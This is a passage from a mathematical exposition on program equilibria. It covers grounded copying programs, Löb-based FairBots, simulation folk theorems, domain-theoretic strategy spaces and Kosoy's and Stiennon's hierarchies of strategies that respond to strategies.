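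Tennenholtz also proved a *folk theorem*, which identifies all the payoffs an equilibrium can support. A player's *minimax* payoff is the most they can get when the others choose strategies to keep that payoff as low as possible. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states the theorem for a set of programs restricted to avoid problems with halting. Payoffs occur in some program equilibrium exactly when independent strategies can produce them and every player gets at least their minimax payoff.

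In the Prisoner's Dilemma the minimax payoff is 1, so the theorem allows some lopsided agreements. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. The first player then expects 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because any change to its program would trigger permanent defection.

### Copying, with a chance of answering outright

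A program that runs its opponent and copies the result is unaffected by how the opponent's code is written. But when two such programs play each other, they loop forever. Any valuation shared by both programs solves their equations, and the least solution is the valuation with zero mass.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, removes the loop with a small change. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent and copies its move. When two of these *grounded* copiers meet, their probabilities of cooperation, c and c′, satisfy

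c = ε + (1 − ε)c′ and c′ = ε + (1 − ε)c.

With ε = 0.1, each program's probability of cooperating follows the chain 0, 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, and so on. The nth member is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, so the limit is 1. The probability of defection stays at 0 because each program defects only by copying a defection. Both programs therefore cooperate with probability 1, and since no probability mass is missing, the equations have no other solution.

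The outcome depends on which move the programs make outright. If both defected outright with probability ε instead, they would end up defecting with probability 1, however small ε was. Any distribution shared by both programs satisfies the copiers' equations, and grounding selects one.

To see whether mutual grounded copying is an equilibrium, suppose one player switches to a program that cooperates with probability q against the grounded copier. The copier then cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9q. The two final moves are independent, so with the payoffs above the deviating player expects

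1.4 + 2.5q − 0.9q².

This payoff rises from 1.4 at q = 0 to 3 at q = 1, so deviating never helps. The same calculation gives an equilibrium for every ε up to 1/3. Above that, the copier cooperates unconditionally too often. At ε = 1/2, for example, a player who cooperates half the time gets 3.125, more than the 3 from always cooperating.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The move the program makes without simulating corresponds to the first round, and each layer of simulation adds another round. Any strategy for a repeated game that depends only on the opponent's last move can become a program of this kind. The program also shares a weakness of tit for tat, since it cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated anyway.

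The drawback is running time. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 9 when ε = 0.1 and grows without limit as ε shrinks. Filan objects that most of this work is wasted repetition. Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the nesting depth at random, without running the intermediate calls.

### Two simulations in every call

In a game with three players, a program may need to simulate both opponents. Suppose that each program cooperates outright with probability 1/3, and otherwise runs two simulations and cooperates only if both halt. The simulations are independent, and each halts with the same probability p as the program itself, so

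p = 1/3 + (2/3)p².

This equation has two solutions, 1/2 and 1. The least fixed point is 1/2, because if one stage of the chain is at most 1/2, the next is at most 1/3 + (2/3)(1/4) = 1/2. The chain approaches that bound quickly, whereas the single-simulation chain with ε = 0.1 starts lower and continues to 1:

| Stage | One simulation, ε = 0.1 | Two simulations, ε = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
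| 1 | 0.100 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.444 |
| 4 | 0.344 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.477 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.497 |
| Limit | 1 | 1/2 |

The program with two simulations cooperates half the time and runs forever the other half, even though each call has a one-in-three chance of stopping immediately. Each call makes 4/3 new calls on average, so the expected number of calls at depth n is (4/3)ⁿ, and the tree of simulations may gain new branches faster than existing ones end.

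The solution p = 1 is also consistent, since the program would be certain to halt if both simulations were. But no execution produces this certainty, because it would have to come from infinitely deep in the tree. An analyst who looked only for consistent probabilities might accept p = 1 and wrongly conclude that the programs always cooperate.

For general ε, the two solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and the second is smaller when ε < 1/2. With ε = 0.1, the program halts with probability 1/9. At ε = 1/2, the two solutions coincide and the program halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite.

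Cooper and colleagues fix the problem by controlling the random numbers the simulations receive. A program reads a long sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it deletes that number and runs all its simulations on the same remaining sequence. The simulations then stop at the first number below ε, so the probability that both halt is p instead of p². The equation becomes p = ε + (1 − ε)p, whose only solution is 1. The tree still contains exponentially many calls, but most are duplicates. If the program stores and reuses the results, and its response rule is quick to compute, its expected running time is polynomial in 1/ε.

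### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, program A copies B's predicted move and B reverses A's. If μ is A's valuation and ν is B's, the equations are μ = ν and ν = swap(μ), where swap exchanges the masses of Heads and Tails. The solutions are the pairs in which both programs have valuation (h, h), for any h from 0 to 1/2. The greatest solution, h = 1/2, is the Nash equilibrium, in which both programs play a fair coin. The least fixed point is h = 0, where neither program moves.

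Grounding helps here too. Suppose that with probability ε each program plays Heads outright, and otherwise it copies or reverses as before. No mass is missing in the limit, and the probabilities of Heads, a and b, satisfy

a = ε + (1 − ε)b and b = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − a).

For ε = 0.1, the solution is a ≈ 0.552 and b ≈ 0.503. As ε approaches 0, both probabilities approach 1/2 whatever the programs play outright, so grounded copying can come close to the equilibrium. At ε = 0, the programs are ungrounded and the least fixed point has zero mass, which means they produce no output.

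Copying is a crude way to respond to a prediction. A player who knows the opponent's probabilities should choose the best reply to them. Let (h, t) be the opponent's probabilities of Heads and Tails, and consider the matching player's reply:

- play Heads if h > 1/2;
- play Tails if t > 1/2;
- otherwise give no answer.

This is a Scott-continuous map from V≤1({Heads, Tails}) to the three-point order {⊥, Heads, Tails}. A finite computation can confirm each of the first two conditions when it holds, and they cannot both hold because h + t ≤ 1. The player therefore never retracts an answer as more information arrives. The other player uses the same conditions with the replies reversed.

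Neither condition holds at zero mass, so the chain starts at (⊥, ⊥) and stays there. There is no other fixed point, since one player would switch at every definite pair of moves. The equilibrium (1/2, 1/2) is not a fixed point of these maps, because each player's map returns ⊥ when the opponent plays a fair coin.

Continuity rules out every rule for ties that would solve this, including one that tosses a coin when h = t = 1/2.

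**Claim.** Let R be a Scott-continuous map from V≤1({Heads, Tails}) to itself. Suppose that, on distributions of mass one, R returns Heads with probability one whenever h > 1/2 and Tails with probability one whenever t > 1/2. Then R maps the fair coin to the zero valuation.

*Proof.* For a small δ > 0, the valuation (1/2 − δ, 1/2 − δ) lies below both (1/2 + δ, 1/2 − δ) and (1/2 − δ, 1/2 + δ). R sends these two distributions to certain Heads and certain Tails. Since R preserves order, it must send (1/2 − δ, 1/2 − δ) to something below both, and the only such valuation is zero. The fair coin is the limit of these valuations as δ shrinks, so by continuity R sends it to zero as well. ∎

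A program that sees only lower bounds on h and t can never confirm that the two are equal. If they are equal and the program answers after finitely many bounds, then as far as it can tell, the true probabilities could still favour either move. The equilibrium of matching pennies is exactly this tie, where a continuous best reply has to return no move. Kakutani's theorem avoids the problem by allowing a set of replies there.

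### Why total mass one does not help

Allowing only distributions of mass one would exclude non-termination, but the chain would then have no least element to start from, since no two distinct distributions of mass one on a set of moves are comparable. The only directed sets would be single distributions, so every map would be Scott-continuous and the order would no longer constrain the maps.

For example, the map that sends the probability p of Heads to 0 when p ≥ 1/2 and to 1 otherwise is Scott-continuous for this order but has no fixed point, while the copiers' map has many. So the order doesn't guarantee that a solution exists or determine which one to select when there are several.

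Allowing missing mass restores the theorem, but mutual prediction often leads to equations with several solutions of mass one, and then the least fixed point can't be any of them. All the mass is missing with two copiers and with ungrounded matching pennies, and half is missing with two simulations per call. These least fixed points correctly describe programs that run each other, but not agents that settle on a prediction by some other means. Keeping a set of distributions instead of a single one, or using an oracle that randomises at exact ties, gives more informative solutions but abandons part of this framework.

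### Agents that search for proofs

Reasoning about a program does not always require running it. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers, that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Otherwise, it defects. If PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

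Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious. Each needs a proof that the other cooperates, which depends on whether the other finds a proof, and so on. The regress looks the same as the copiers', but here cooperation follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □φ stands for the arithmetical sentence stating that φ has a proof in PA.

**Löb's theorem.** If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

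*Proof.* Suppose PA proves □φ → φ, and add ¬φ to PA as a new axiom. The extended system proves ¬□φ, which states that PA does not prove φ. This is equivalent to the consistency of the extended system, since a contradiction derived from ¬φ would amount to a proof of φ. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The extended system is therefore inconsistent, so PA proves φ. ∎

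Now let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second cooperates with the first". The argument has five steps:

1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part, and PA can verify this, so it proves □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Combining the last two steps, PA proves □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
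5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A ∧ B.

Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate. The argument uses only what each program does, so different programmers may write the two FairBots in different programming languages. The FairBots may even use different formal systems, provided these share a suitable common core.

The copiers satisfy a = b and b = a, so any answer they share is a solution. The FairBots satisfy a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a. Barasz and colleagues use a theorem of provability logic, by which such equations have exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, when every reference to the unknown sentences lies inside a □. They contrast this with earlier work by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, who looked for fixed points of strategies that depend directly on the opponent's output and often found several or none.

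The same logic can also produce mutual defection because, as Oesterheld points out to Filan, "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels here. If a program defects when it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then two copies of it defect against each other. Filan calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, which the programmer must set up to produce cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues use the symmetry between the labels to work out what happens when this defecting program, CupodBot, meets DupocBot, a FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. Swapping the two labels turns any proof into another proof of the same length and turns DupocBot into CupodBot, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates. This had been an open problem, and the proof assistant Lean has checked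 the solution.

A real program has to limit the length of the proofs it searches for, since no algorithm can decide in general whether a proof exists. Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two length-limited FairBots cooperate once the limit is large enough. His post *osgt is weird* stresses how surprising this is, since a program with a finite limit cannot write out a complete simulation of a copy that is itself writing out a complete simulation, and so on. The proof of cooperation uses a short general argument instead of these nested simulations.

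Proof search also gives definite results in matching pennies, but with a drawback. Suppose A plays Heads if PA proves that B plays Heads, and Tails otherwise. Suppose B plays Heads if PA proves that A plays Tails, and Tails otherwise. Assume that PA proves only true statements.

- Suppose PA proved that B plays Heads. Then A would play Heads. But B would really play Heads, which requires a proof that A plays Tails. This is a contradiction, so A finds no proof and plays Tails.
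- Suppose PA proved that A plays Tails. Then B would play Heads, and PA could verify this by checking the proof that B had found. So A would have its proof and play Heads, another contradiction. B therefore finds no proof and plays Tails.

Both play Tails and A wins, although B would have won if it could have proved that A plays Tails. The outcome also depends on B's default move. If B instead plays Tails when PA proves that A plays Heads, and otherwise plays Heads, a similar argument shows that A plays Tails and B plays Heads, so B wins. The diagonal argument still applies to these programs, but it now shows that one of them cannot find a proof, rather than that they loop.

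FairBot, like the grounded copier, cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against such programs because it also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. This proof may assume that PA is consistent. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

Cooper and colleagues raise a more serious practical limitation, which is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, while running one is easy. The proof-based and simulation-based approaches are compatible, though, and *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), also by Oesterheld, covers what happens when programs of each kind meet. In the simplest case, one program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove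 against a grounded copier, because the copier either cooperates outright or copies the cooperation. The proof-searching program cooperates without simulating anything, so the copier's simulation of it halts, and the copier cooperates too.

### Which outcomes simulation can sustain

*Math for AI safety* (2026) divides cooperative programs into those that compare source code, those that rely on Löb's theorem, and those that simulate each other. Tennenholtz's folk theorem concerns programs that compare source code, and Cooper and colleagues ask how much of it holds for programs that simulate each other.

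If all programs can read a shared random sequence, there is provably an equilibrium of programs that simulate each other with synchronised stopping for any payoffs that the players can achieve, possibly by coordinating their random choices, and that give each player strictly more than their minimax level. The programs in effect play a repeated game in their simulations. Because they all observe the same history, they can agree on who deviated first and punish that player together.

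Without shared randomness, the theorem fails. The counterexample is a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one defects and no more than one of the others hires a lawyer, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

Two lawyers can deter a defector, but one has no effect. Suppose that pirate 1 secretly defects with probability 3/4. Each of the others simulates pirate 1 using private random numbers, so pirate 1 can arrange that each detects a defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other and of what pirate 1 actually does. If each hires a lawyer upon detecting a defection, both do so with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1 then expects 10.75, or about 10.66 if the other two instead punish by defecting themselves. Both are more than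 the 10 it would get from cooperating.

This calculation applies to programs that follow the synchronised stopping scheme. A more general theorem in the same paper covers all programs that use their opponents' code only by running it, as long as their halting does not depend on which moves they observe. The argument relies on the depth of simulation. The probability that a program's simulations reach depth t or more is the mass still missing after t stages of the chain whose supremum is the least fixed point.

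A program can choose to defect only when its own simulations reach at least depth t, and another program then sees the defection only if its simulations reach depth t + 1. Let t be the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4. To deter pirate 1 from defecting at that depth, pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4. But pirate 2 could also defect at depth t + 1, and to deter that, pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t. Since the programs halt, the missing mass must eventually shrink, and a defector can exploit the last depth that the simulations are still likely to reach.

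The folk theorem holds without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. In such games, only how often each punishment occurs matters, not whether the punishments coincide. In one of the paper's examples, two players can each gain 5 by defecting, and the resulting punishments reduce the defector's payoff by 6 when both observers respond. If the defection occurs with probability q, each observer detects it with probability at least q(1 − ε), so the expected gain is at most 5q − 6q(1 − ε), which is negative when ε is below 1/6.

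Asymmetric programs can sometimes do better still. Suppose player 1 has $3 and may keep it or send it to player 2. Money sent doubles to $6, and player 2 may keep all of it or return $4. Player 2 submits a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 submits one that simulates player 2's program and sends the money only if the simulation returns the $4. If player 2's program instead kept everything a quarter of the time, player 2's expected payoff would be 0.75 × $3 = $2.25, more than the $2 from always returning the $4. But if player 1 runs two independent simulations and requires both to return the $4, a program that keeps everything with probability q gives player 2 an expected payoff of 2 − 6q² + 4q³ dollars, which is never more than $2. The second simulation creates no risk of endless branching, because player 2's program runs no simulations.

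Researchers have not yet determined exactly which outcomes simulation can sustain without shared randomness. Oesterheld also told Filan that nobody had yet proved a full folk theorem for proof-searching programs with shared randomness, although he expected one to hold.

More recent work relaxes the assumption that programs can read each other's code in full. In Duclaux and colleagues' model, each program receives only a probability distribution over its opponent's possible programs. They prove that if each player can always switch to a program that makes any desired move without changing what the opponent observes, the pure program equilibria produce exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

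## Strategies that take strategies as input

The equations μ = F(ν) and ν = G(μ) describe programs that respond to each other's final moves. A program that reads its opponent's source code has more to respond to. It can work out how the opponent would react to different programs, itself included, and choose its own reactions accordingly. Such a program is a function whose input is the opponent's whole strategy. But the opponent's strategy is a function of the same kind, so the space of strategies appears in its own definition. In the simplest case, the space X has to satisfy

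X ≅ [X → X],

where [X → X] is the space of functions from X to itself and ≅ means that the two spaces match point for point, with the same order.

### Why sets don't work

Among ordinary sets, only a one-point set satisfies this equation. If every function from X to X corresponds to some element of X, then by Lawvere's argument every such function has a fixed point. But if X contains two different points a and b, the function that sends a to b and everything else to a has no fixed point. The empty set also fails, because it has no elements but has exactly one function to itself.

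This problem is older than the study of program games. Abramsky and Jung trace domain theory partly to the untyped λ-calculus, a small programming language in which every term is a function that accepts any term as input. The term λx.xx applies its input to itself, so that input has to be both an element of X and a function on X. Ordinary programming languages also let programmers define data types by equations of this sort. Grodin (2023) notes in *Recursive Types via Domain Theory* that sets cannot interpret all of these types, but domains can.

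Scott solved this by admitting only Scott-continuous functions. On a dcpo with a least element, every such function has a fixed point, so Lawvere's argument no longer produces a contradiction. From here on, [X → Y] means the Scott-continuous functions from X to Y, where f ≤ g if f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x.

### Building the space in stages

We solve a domain equation by repeating the proof of the least fixed point theorem with spaces in place of points. We first need to define what it means for one space to contain less information than another.

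Let X and Y be dcpos with least elements. An *embedding–projection pair* from X to Y consists of Scott-continuous maps e: X → Y and p: Y → X such that

- p(e(x)) = x for every x in X;
- e(p(y)) ≤ y for every y in Y.

The embedding e places a copy of X inside Y. The projection p sends each y to its best approximation in X. For example, {⊥, Heads} embeds in {⊥, Heads, Tails}, and the projection sends Tails to ⊥. Each map determines the other, because p(y) is the largest x with e(x) ≤ y.

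Using pairs solves a difficulty with function spaces. Suppose that X grows to X′ by a pair (e, p) and Y grows to Y′ by a pair (e′, p′). A function f from X to Y should then become a function from X′ to Y′, but f doesn't accept inputs from X′. The projection p supplies the missing step. It carries the new input back to X, where f can act on it, so we send f to e′ ∘ f ∘ p. In the other direction, we send a function g from X′ to Y′ to p′ ∘ g ∘ e. These two operations are themselves an embedding–projection pair, since

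p′ ∘ e′ ∘ f ∘ p ∘ e = f and e′ ∘ p′ ∘ g ∘ e ∘ p ≤ g.

The enlarged version of f ignores any detail of its input that an input to f could not contain. Jia and colleagues credit this treatment of function types to Michael Smyth and Gordon Plotkin.

Let F be a construction that turns spaces into spaces and pairs into pairs. Start with a one-point space X₀ and put Xₙ₊₁ = F(Xₙ). The single point of X₀ embeds in X₁ as its least element, which gives a pair from X₀ to X₁. Applying F repeatedly to this pair gives pairs from X₁ to X₂, from X₂ to X₃, and so on. The *bilimit* X∞ of this growing sequence consists of all sequences (x₀, x₁, x₂, …) such that each xₙ belongs to Xₙ and is the projection of xₙ₊₁. We order these sequences entry by entry. An element of X∞ is thus a series of consistent, increasingly detailed descriptions, and it is the least upper bound of those descriptions once we embed them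 in X∞.

The construction F is *locally continuous* if its action on maps preserves order and least upper bounds of directed sets. In that case F(X∞) ≅ X∞. For each n, there is a map on X∞ that projects each element to stage n and embeds the result back. These maps increase with n, and their least upper bound is the identity. F preserves that least upper bound, so the stages F(X₀), F(X₁), … approximate every element of F(X∞) in the same way. Hence F(X∞) is the bilimit of the sequence F(X₀), F(X₁), …. This sequence is the original one without X₀, and it has the same bilimit because x₁ determines x₀.

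The two proofs correspond line by line:

| Least fixed point | Domain equation |
|---|---|
| Point x | Space X |
| x ≤ y | Embedding–projection pair from X to Y |
| ⊥ | One-point space |
| Least upper bound of a chain | Bilimit |
| Scott-continuous map | Locally continuous construction |
| f(x) = x | F(X) ≅ X |

Products, sums and function spaces are all locally continuous, and so are combinations of them. The method also solves several equations at once.

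For X ≅ [X → X], the sequence never grows from a single point, because a one-point space has only one map to itself. One remedy is to start from two points, ⊥ < ⊤, embed each point as a constant function, and project each function g to g(⊥). The first stages then have 2, 3 and 10 elements, and the sequence keeps growing. Scott used this construction to obtain a model of the λ-calculus with more than one element. The other remedy is to change the equation so that F adds a new least element below [X → X]. Starting from a single point, the first stages then have 1, 2, 4 and 36 elements. The added element distinguishes a program that never produces a function from one that produces a function that never returns anything.

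### Two players with two moves

Alex Appel, a researcher who writes online as Diffractor, suggested an example with one space of strategies for each player. Write M for the three-point order {⊥, Heads, Tails}. The equations are

A ≅ [B → A] ⊕ M and B ≅ [A → B] ⊕ M.

Here ⊕ is the *coalesced sum*, which places two orders side by side and merges their least elements. A strategy for the first player is therefore either a plain move or a rule that takes the second player's strategy and returns another strategy for the first player, which may also be a rule.

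Both spaces start with one point. There is one rule from a point to a point, and it merges with ⊥, so the first stage is just M, with 3 strategies. The second stage is [M → M] ⊕ M. To count the rules in [M → M], consider how a rule treats an opponent that never answers. If it plays Heads anyway, it has to play Heads against everything, because more information about the opponent cannot retract an answer. The same holds for Tails. If instead it returns ⊥, its replies to Heads and to Tails are free, which allows 3 × 3 = 9 rules. So there are 11 rules, and merging the rule that always returns ⊥ with the bottom of M leaves 11 + 3 − 1 = 13 strategies:

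| Strategy | Number |
|---|---|
| Never answers | 1 |
| Plain Heads or plain Tails | 2 |
| Rule that plays a fixed move against everything, even silence | 2 |
| Rule that plays a fixed move once the opponent has moved | 2 |
| Copies the opponent's move | 1 |
| Reverses the opponent's move | 1 |
| Answers only one of the opponent's two moves | 4 |

The third stage has 140,970,679 strategies, because its rules can respond differently to each of the 13 strategies in the second.

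When two strategies play each other, each step replaces every rule with the result of applying it to the other strategy and leaves plain moves unchanged. The steps repeat until both players have a plain move. A player who never reaches one gets the result ⊥. The map from pairs of strategies to outcomes is the least fixed point of this recursion, so it is Scott-continuous.

When the second-stage copying strategy plays against its counterpart in B, each copier first projects its opponent to the first stage, because a second-stage rule accepts only first-stage inputs. The first stage contains only plain moves and ⊥, and a copier isn't a plain move, so its projection is ⊥. Each copier therefore outputs ⊥ and the outcome is (⊥, ⊥), as in the earlier analysis of two programs that simulate each other.

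The second-stage copier also returns ⊥ against the rule that always plays Heads, since that rule's projection is ⊥, so it only crudely approximates copying. The third stage contains a better copier, which can read second-stage rules. It takes over the rule "always play Heads" from its opponent and plays Heads one step later. These copiers approximate a copier in the bilimit that returns any opponent's strategy unchanged. When two copies of the bilimit copier play each other, they swap strategies, which leaves the pair unchanged, so neither ever moves even though the copying is exact. A comment on Appel's essay *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory* proposes a one-line version of the same equation and accepts this outcome.

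The elements of A and B are behaviours, so two programs that respond identically to every opponent are the same point, and a rule on these spaces cannot treat them differently. This excludes CliqueBot, which compares source code, and FairBot when it is defined as a rule that searches for proofs about a given program, since what PA can prove depends on how the program is written. The same comment suggests keeping, with each strategy, the expression that defines it. A rule could then refer to proofs about the opponent as well as to the opponent's behaviour.

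### Adding probability

Modeling random strategies requires valuations inside the equation, and the staged construction still works if V is locally continuous. A Scott-continuous map f from X to Y also acts on valuations, by moving the mass at each x to f(x). The new valuation gives an open set U the mass ν(f⁻¹(U)). If e and p are an embedding–projection pair, embedding and then projecting returns all mass to where it began, while projecting and then embedding only moves mass downwards. So V maps embedding–projection pairs to embedding–projection pairs. To see that V is locally continuous, let f be the least upper bound of a directed family of maps fᵢ. Because U is Scott-open, the sets fᵢ⁻¹(U) form a directed family with union f⁻¹(U), and the fourth condition in the definition of a continuous valuation ensures that their masses converge to the mass of f⁻¹(U).

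This argument assumes only that X and Y are dcpos. Jung and Tix note that the powerdomain is locally continuous, and Jones and Plotkin reported in 1989 that recursive domain equations involving it have solutions. In the language that Jia and colleagues study, a function from A to B returns a valuation on B, and programmers may define any type recursively, even when the type being defined is the input of a function. The embeddings in their construction are all deterministic, and randomness enters only through the spaces that the embeddings connect.

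So a version of Appel's equations in which rules return valuations, such as A ≅ [B → V≤1(A)] ⊕ M, has a solution. Appel had left probabilities out, unsure how to include them, and preferred to work with *bifinite domains*, the bilimits of finite orders. A space of probabilities is not bifinite. The construction can use dcpos, which form a Cartesian closed category and whose powerdomains are also dcpos. It therefore doesn't have to wait for a Cartesian closed class of continuous domains that contains the valuations on each of its members, although some online discussions supposed that it did.

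Continuity would add a link to computation. Abramsky and Jung describe the continuity of maps as a qualitative approximation to computability that is much easier to check. They argue that this approximation has substance only if infinite objects are limits of finite approximations in some coherent way, which completeness alone doesn't guarantee. A solution over all dcpos may therefore contain strategies that no series of finite descriptions determines. Whether a class of continuous domains can be closed under both function spaces and valuations is a separate and harder problem.

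### Threats about threats

Strategies that respond to strategies have also been studied outside domain theory. Nigel Howard introduced *metagames* in 1968. Chavez and Zhang (2008) describe them in *Metagame Strategies of Nation-States, with Application to Cross-Strait Relations* as models of players who recursively predict each other's conditional strategies.

In *Confusions re*, Appel sorts strategies into levels by what they respond to. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each most wants to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. At the first level, a driver just picks a move. At the second, a driver sees the other's move and reacts to it. At the third, a driver sees how the other reacts and exploits it, for instance by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window so that the other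 has to swerve. At the fourth, a player chooses a way of reacting in order to influence a third-level opponent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such a player might promise to cooperate exactly when the opponent does. Threats also belong to the fourth level, and refusing to reward threats belongs to the fifth.

Each strategy in this hierarchy takes an opponent's strategy from one level down and returns a strategy two levels down. If one player is a level above the other, their strategies resolve step by step into two moves. If both are at the same level, one of them has to go first, and the result may depend on which one does. If each player tries to work out the other's level and act from one above it, they never finish. In Chicken, two drivers crash if both commit to going straight.

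In response to the large number of program equilibria, *Superrationality in arbitrary games* (Kosoy, 2015) proposed a *metathreat hierarchy* that treats players at the same level symmetrically. For example, a version of CliqueBot can cooperate with a copy of itself only with probability p. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, two copies with p = 0.1 earn only 1.29 each, but this is still an equilibrium because a player who switches to another program earns at most 1.

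Kosoy interprets such a program as an infinite tower of threats. The first threat is to punish any behaviour other than cooperating with probability p. The second is to punish anyone who fails to make the first threat, and so on. If the tower were finite, nobody would have a reason to make the highest threat, so nobody would have a reason to make the one below it, and so on down to the first.

Kosoy's hierarchy cuts the tower off in this way. Level-0 strategies are moves. A strategy at level k + 1 takes the opponent's level-k strategy and the results of m coin flips, and returns a level-k strategy. There must be at least one level-k strategy that it can return against every opponent, given suitable coin flips. Two players at level k + 1 define a random process in which, at each step, each player replaces its level-k strategy with its response to the other's. Because of the condition on the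 coin flips, there is a pair of strategies that the process can reach in one step from any other pair, so it has exactly one *stationary distribution*, a distribution over pairs that a further step leaves unchanged. The players play the game by drawing a pair of level-k strategies from this distribution and repeating the procedure one level down.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with three flips, suppose both players always answer cooperation with cooperation, and answer defection with cooperation only when the flips give one particular result out of the eight possible. This strategy is the grounded copier with ε = 1/8, and the stationary distribution again gives mutual cooperation probability 1. Kosoy believes that for large m this kind of strategy, with ε = 2⁻ᵐ, gives the only stable outcome at level 1.

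The notion of stability matters because two players who always defect are also in Nash equilibrium at level 1. Kosoy's test gives each strategy a probability proportional to exp(u/T), where u is its expected payoff and T is a positive "temperature", and then lets T shrink to 0. While T is positive, every opponent has a nonzero probability, so a strategy that does as well as constant defection against a defector, and better against others, has an advantage. The prediction also depends on the size of the payoffs. If a defector earned 7 instead of 5 against a cooperator, alternating exploitation would yield 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Kosoy observes that both players would prefer to cooperate less often in such games.

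Kosoy left open whether the equilibria stabilize at high levels and whether they are efficient. Appel points out that a stationary distribution over pairs generally makes the players' choices correlated, as if they could see shared random bits.

### Higher-order game theory

Nisan Stiennon recast the metathreat hierarchy in terms of domain theory. Let A(0) be the space of moves, and let

A(n + 1) = [ΔA(n) → ΔA(n)],

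where Δ is some space of probability distributions. An agent of order n + 1 has beliefs about which agent of order n it faces, and it returns a random agent of order n to play in its place. Suppose two agents a and b, both of order n + 1, play each other:

1. Find distributions c and d on A(n) such that c = a(d) and d = b(c).
2. Draw an agent of order n from c for the first player and one from d for the second.
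3. Repeat both steps with the new agents until only moves remain, and pay the players.

There may be several pairs (c, d) in the first step. Stiennon takes the average payoff over the random draws and the minimum over the choices of fixed point, which gives a lower bound on what the first player can expect.

In Chicken, an order-0 agent swerves, because that avoids the worst outcome. An order-1 agent plays the best reply to the move it expects. An order-2 agent facing an order-1 opponent works out that the opponent will swerve if it expects the other driver to go straight. So it returns an order-1 agent that goes straight whatever happens, and the opponent swerves. Above order 2, the game becomes a race between the drivers to commit first.

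In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents of orders 0 and 1 defect, since defection has the higher payoff against any fixed move. An order-2 agent considers how its own cooperation changes the opponent's. Stiennon supposes that it will cooperate with probability p if doing so makes the opponent cooperate with probability above p/2. An order-3 agent can exploit an order-2 opponent by promising to cooperate with 0.51 times the opponent's probability of cooperating. The opponent then cooperates with certainty, and the order-3 agent needs to cooperate only 51 per cent of the time.

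The threshold of one half is exactly right for the payoffs used earlier. If the first player cooperates with k times the opponent's probability p, and the two draws are independent, the opponent expects

1 + (4k − 1)p − kp².

This payoff increases up to p = 1 when k is at least 1/2. At k = 0.51 the opponent does best to cooperate fully, which earns the opponent 1.53 and the first player 3.98. If the first player offered only 40 per cent, the opponent would do best to cooperate with probability 0.75, and the first player's payoff would fall to 3.475. The order-3 agent's deal is unequal, but no other outcome improves one player's payoff without reducing the other's.

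Two order-1 agents that play best replies to each other arrive at a Nash equilibrium if the procedure finds a fixed point. Stiennon also describes an order-2 agent that chooses its move by maximising its payoff against the opponent's predicted reaction. An exact maximum over a continuous range isn't computable, so Stiennon suggests replacing it with a distribution that favours high payoffs, such as the result of drawing k options at random and keeping the best.

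### The infinite order

Stiennon expected standard constructions in domain theory to yield agents of infinite order, in a space with

A ≅ [ΔA → ΔA].

There would be nothing above this order, since the next space, [ΔA → ΔA], is A again. Whether the construction works depends on Δ.

If the construction starts from one point and Δ is V1, where total mass is exactly one, then the only valuation on that point is the point mass. There is also only one map from a one-point space to itself, so every stage has one element, as does the bilimit.

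With V≤1, a valuation on a single point is a number from 0 to 1, the probability that the agent halts. The next stage is the space of Scott-continuous maps from [0, 1] to [0, 1], which are the increasing functions that equal their limits from below. It already contains infinitely many agents, including the copier q, the grounded copier 0.1 + 0.9q and the three-player simulator 1/3 + (2/3)q², where q is the probability that the opponent halts. But the original point stood for no particular move and the equation never introduces any, so the resulting agents differ only in when they halt.

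Stiennon's hierarchy starts from the three-point order M, but we cannot do so here because we would need an embedding of M in [ΔM → ΔM], and none exists for either choice of Δ.

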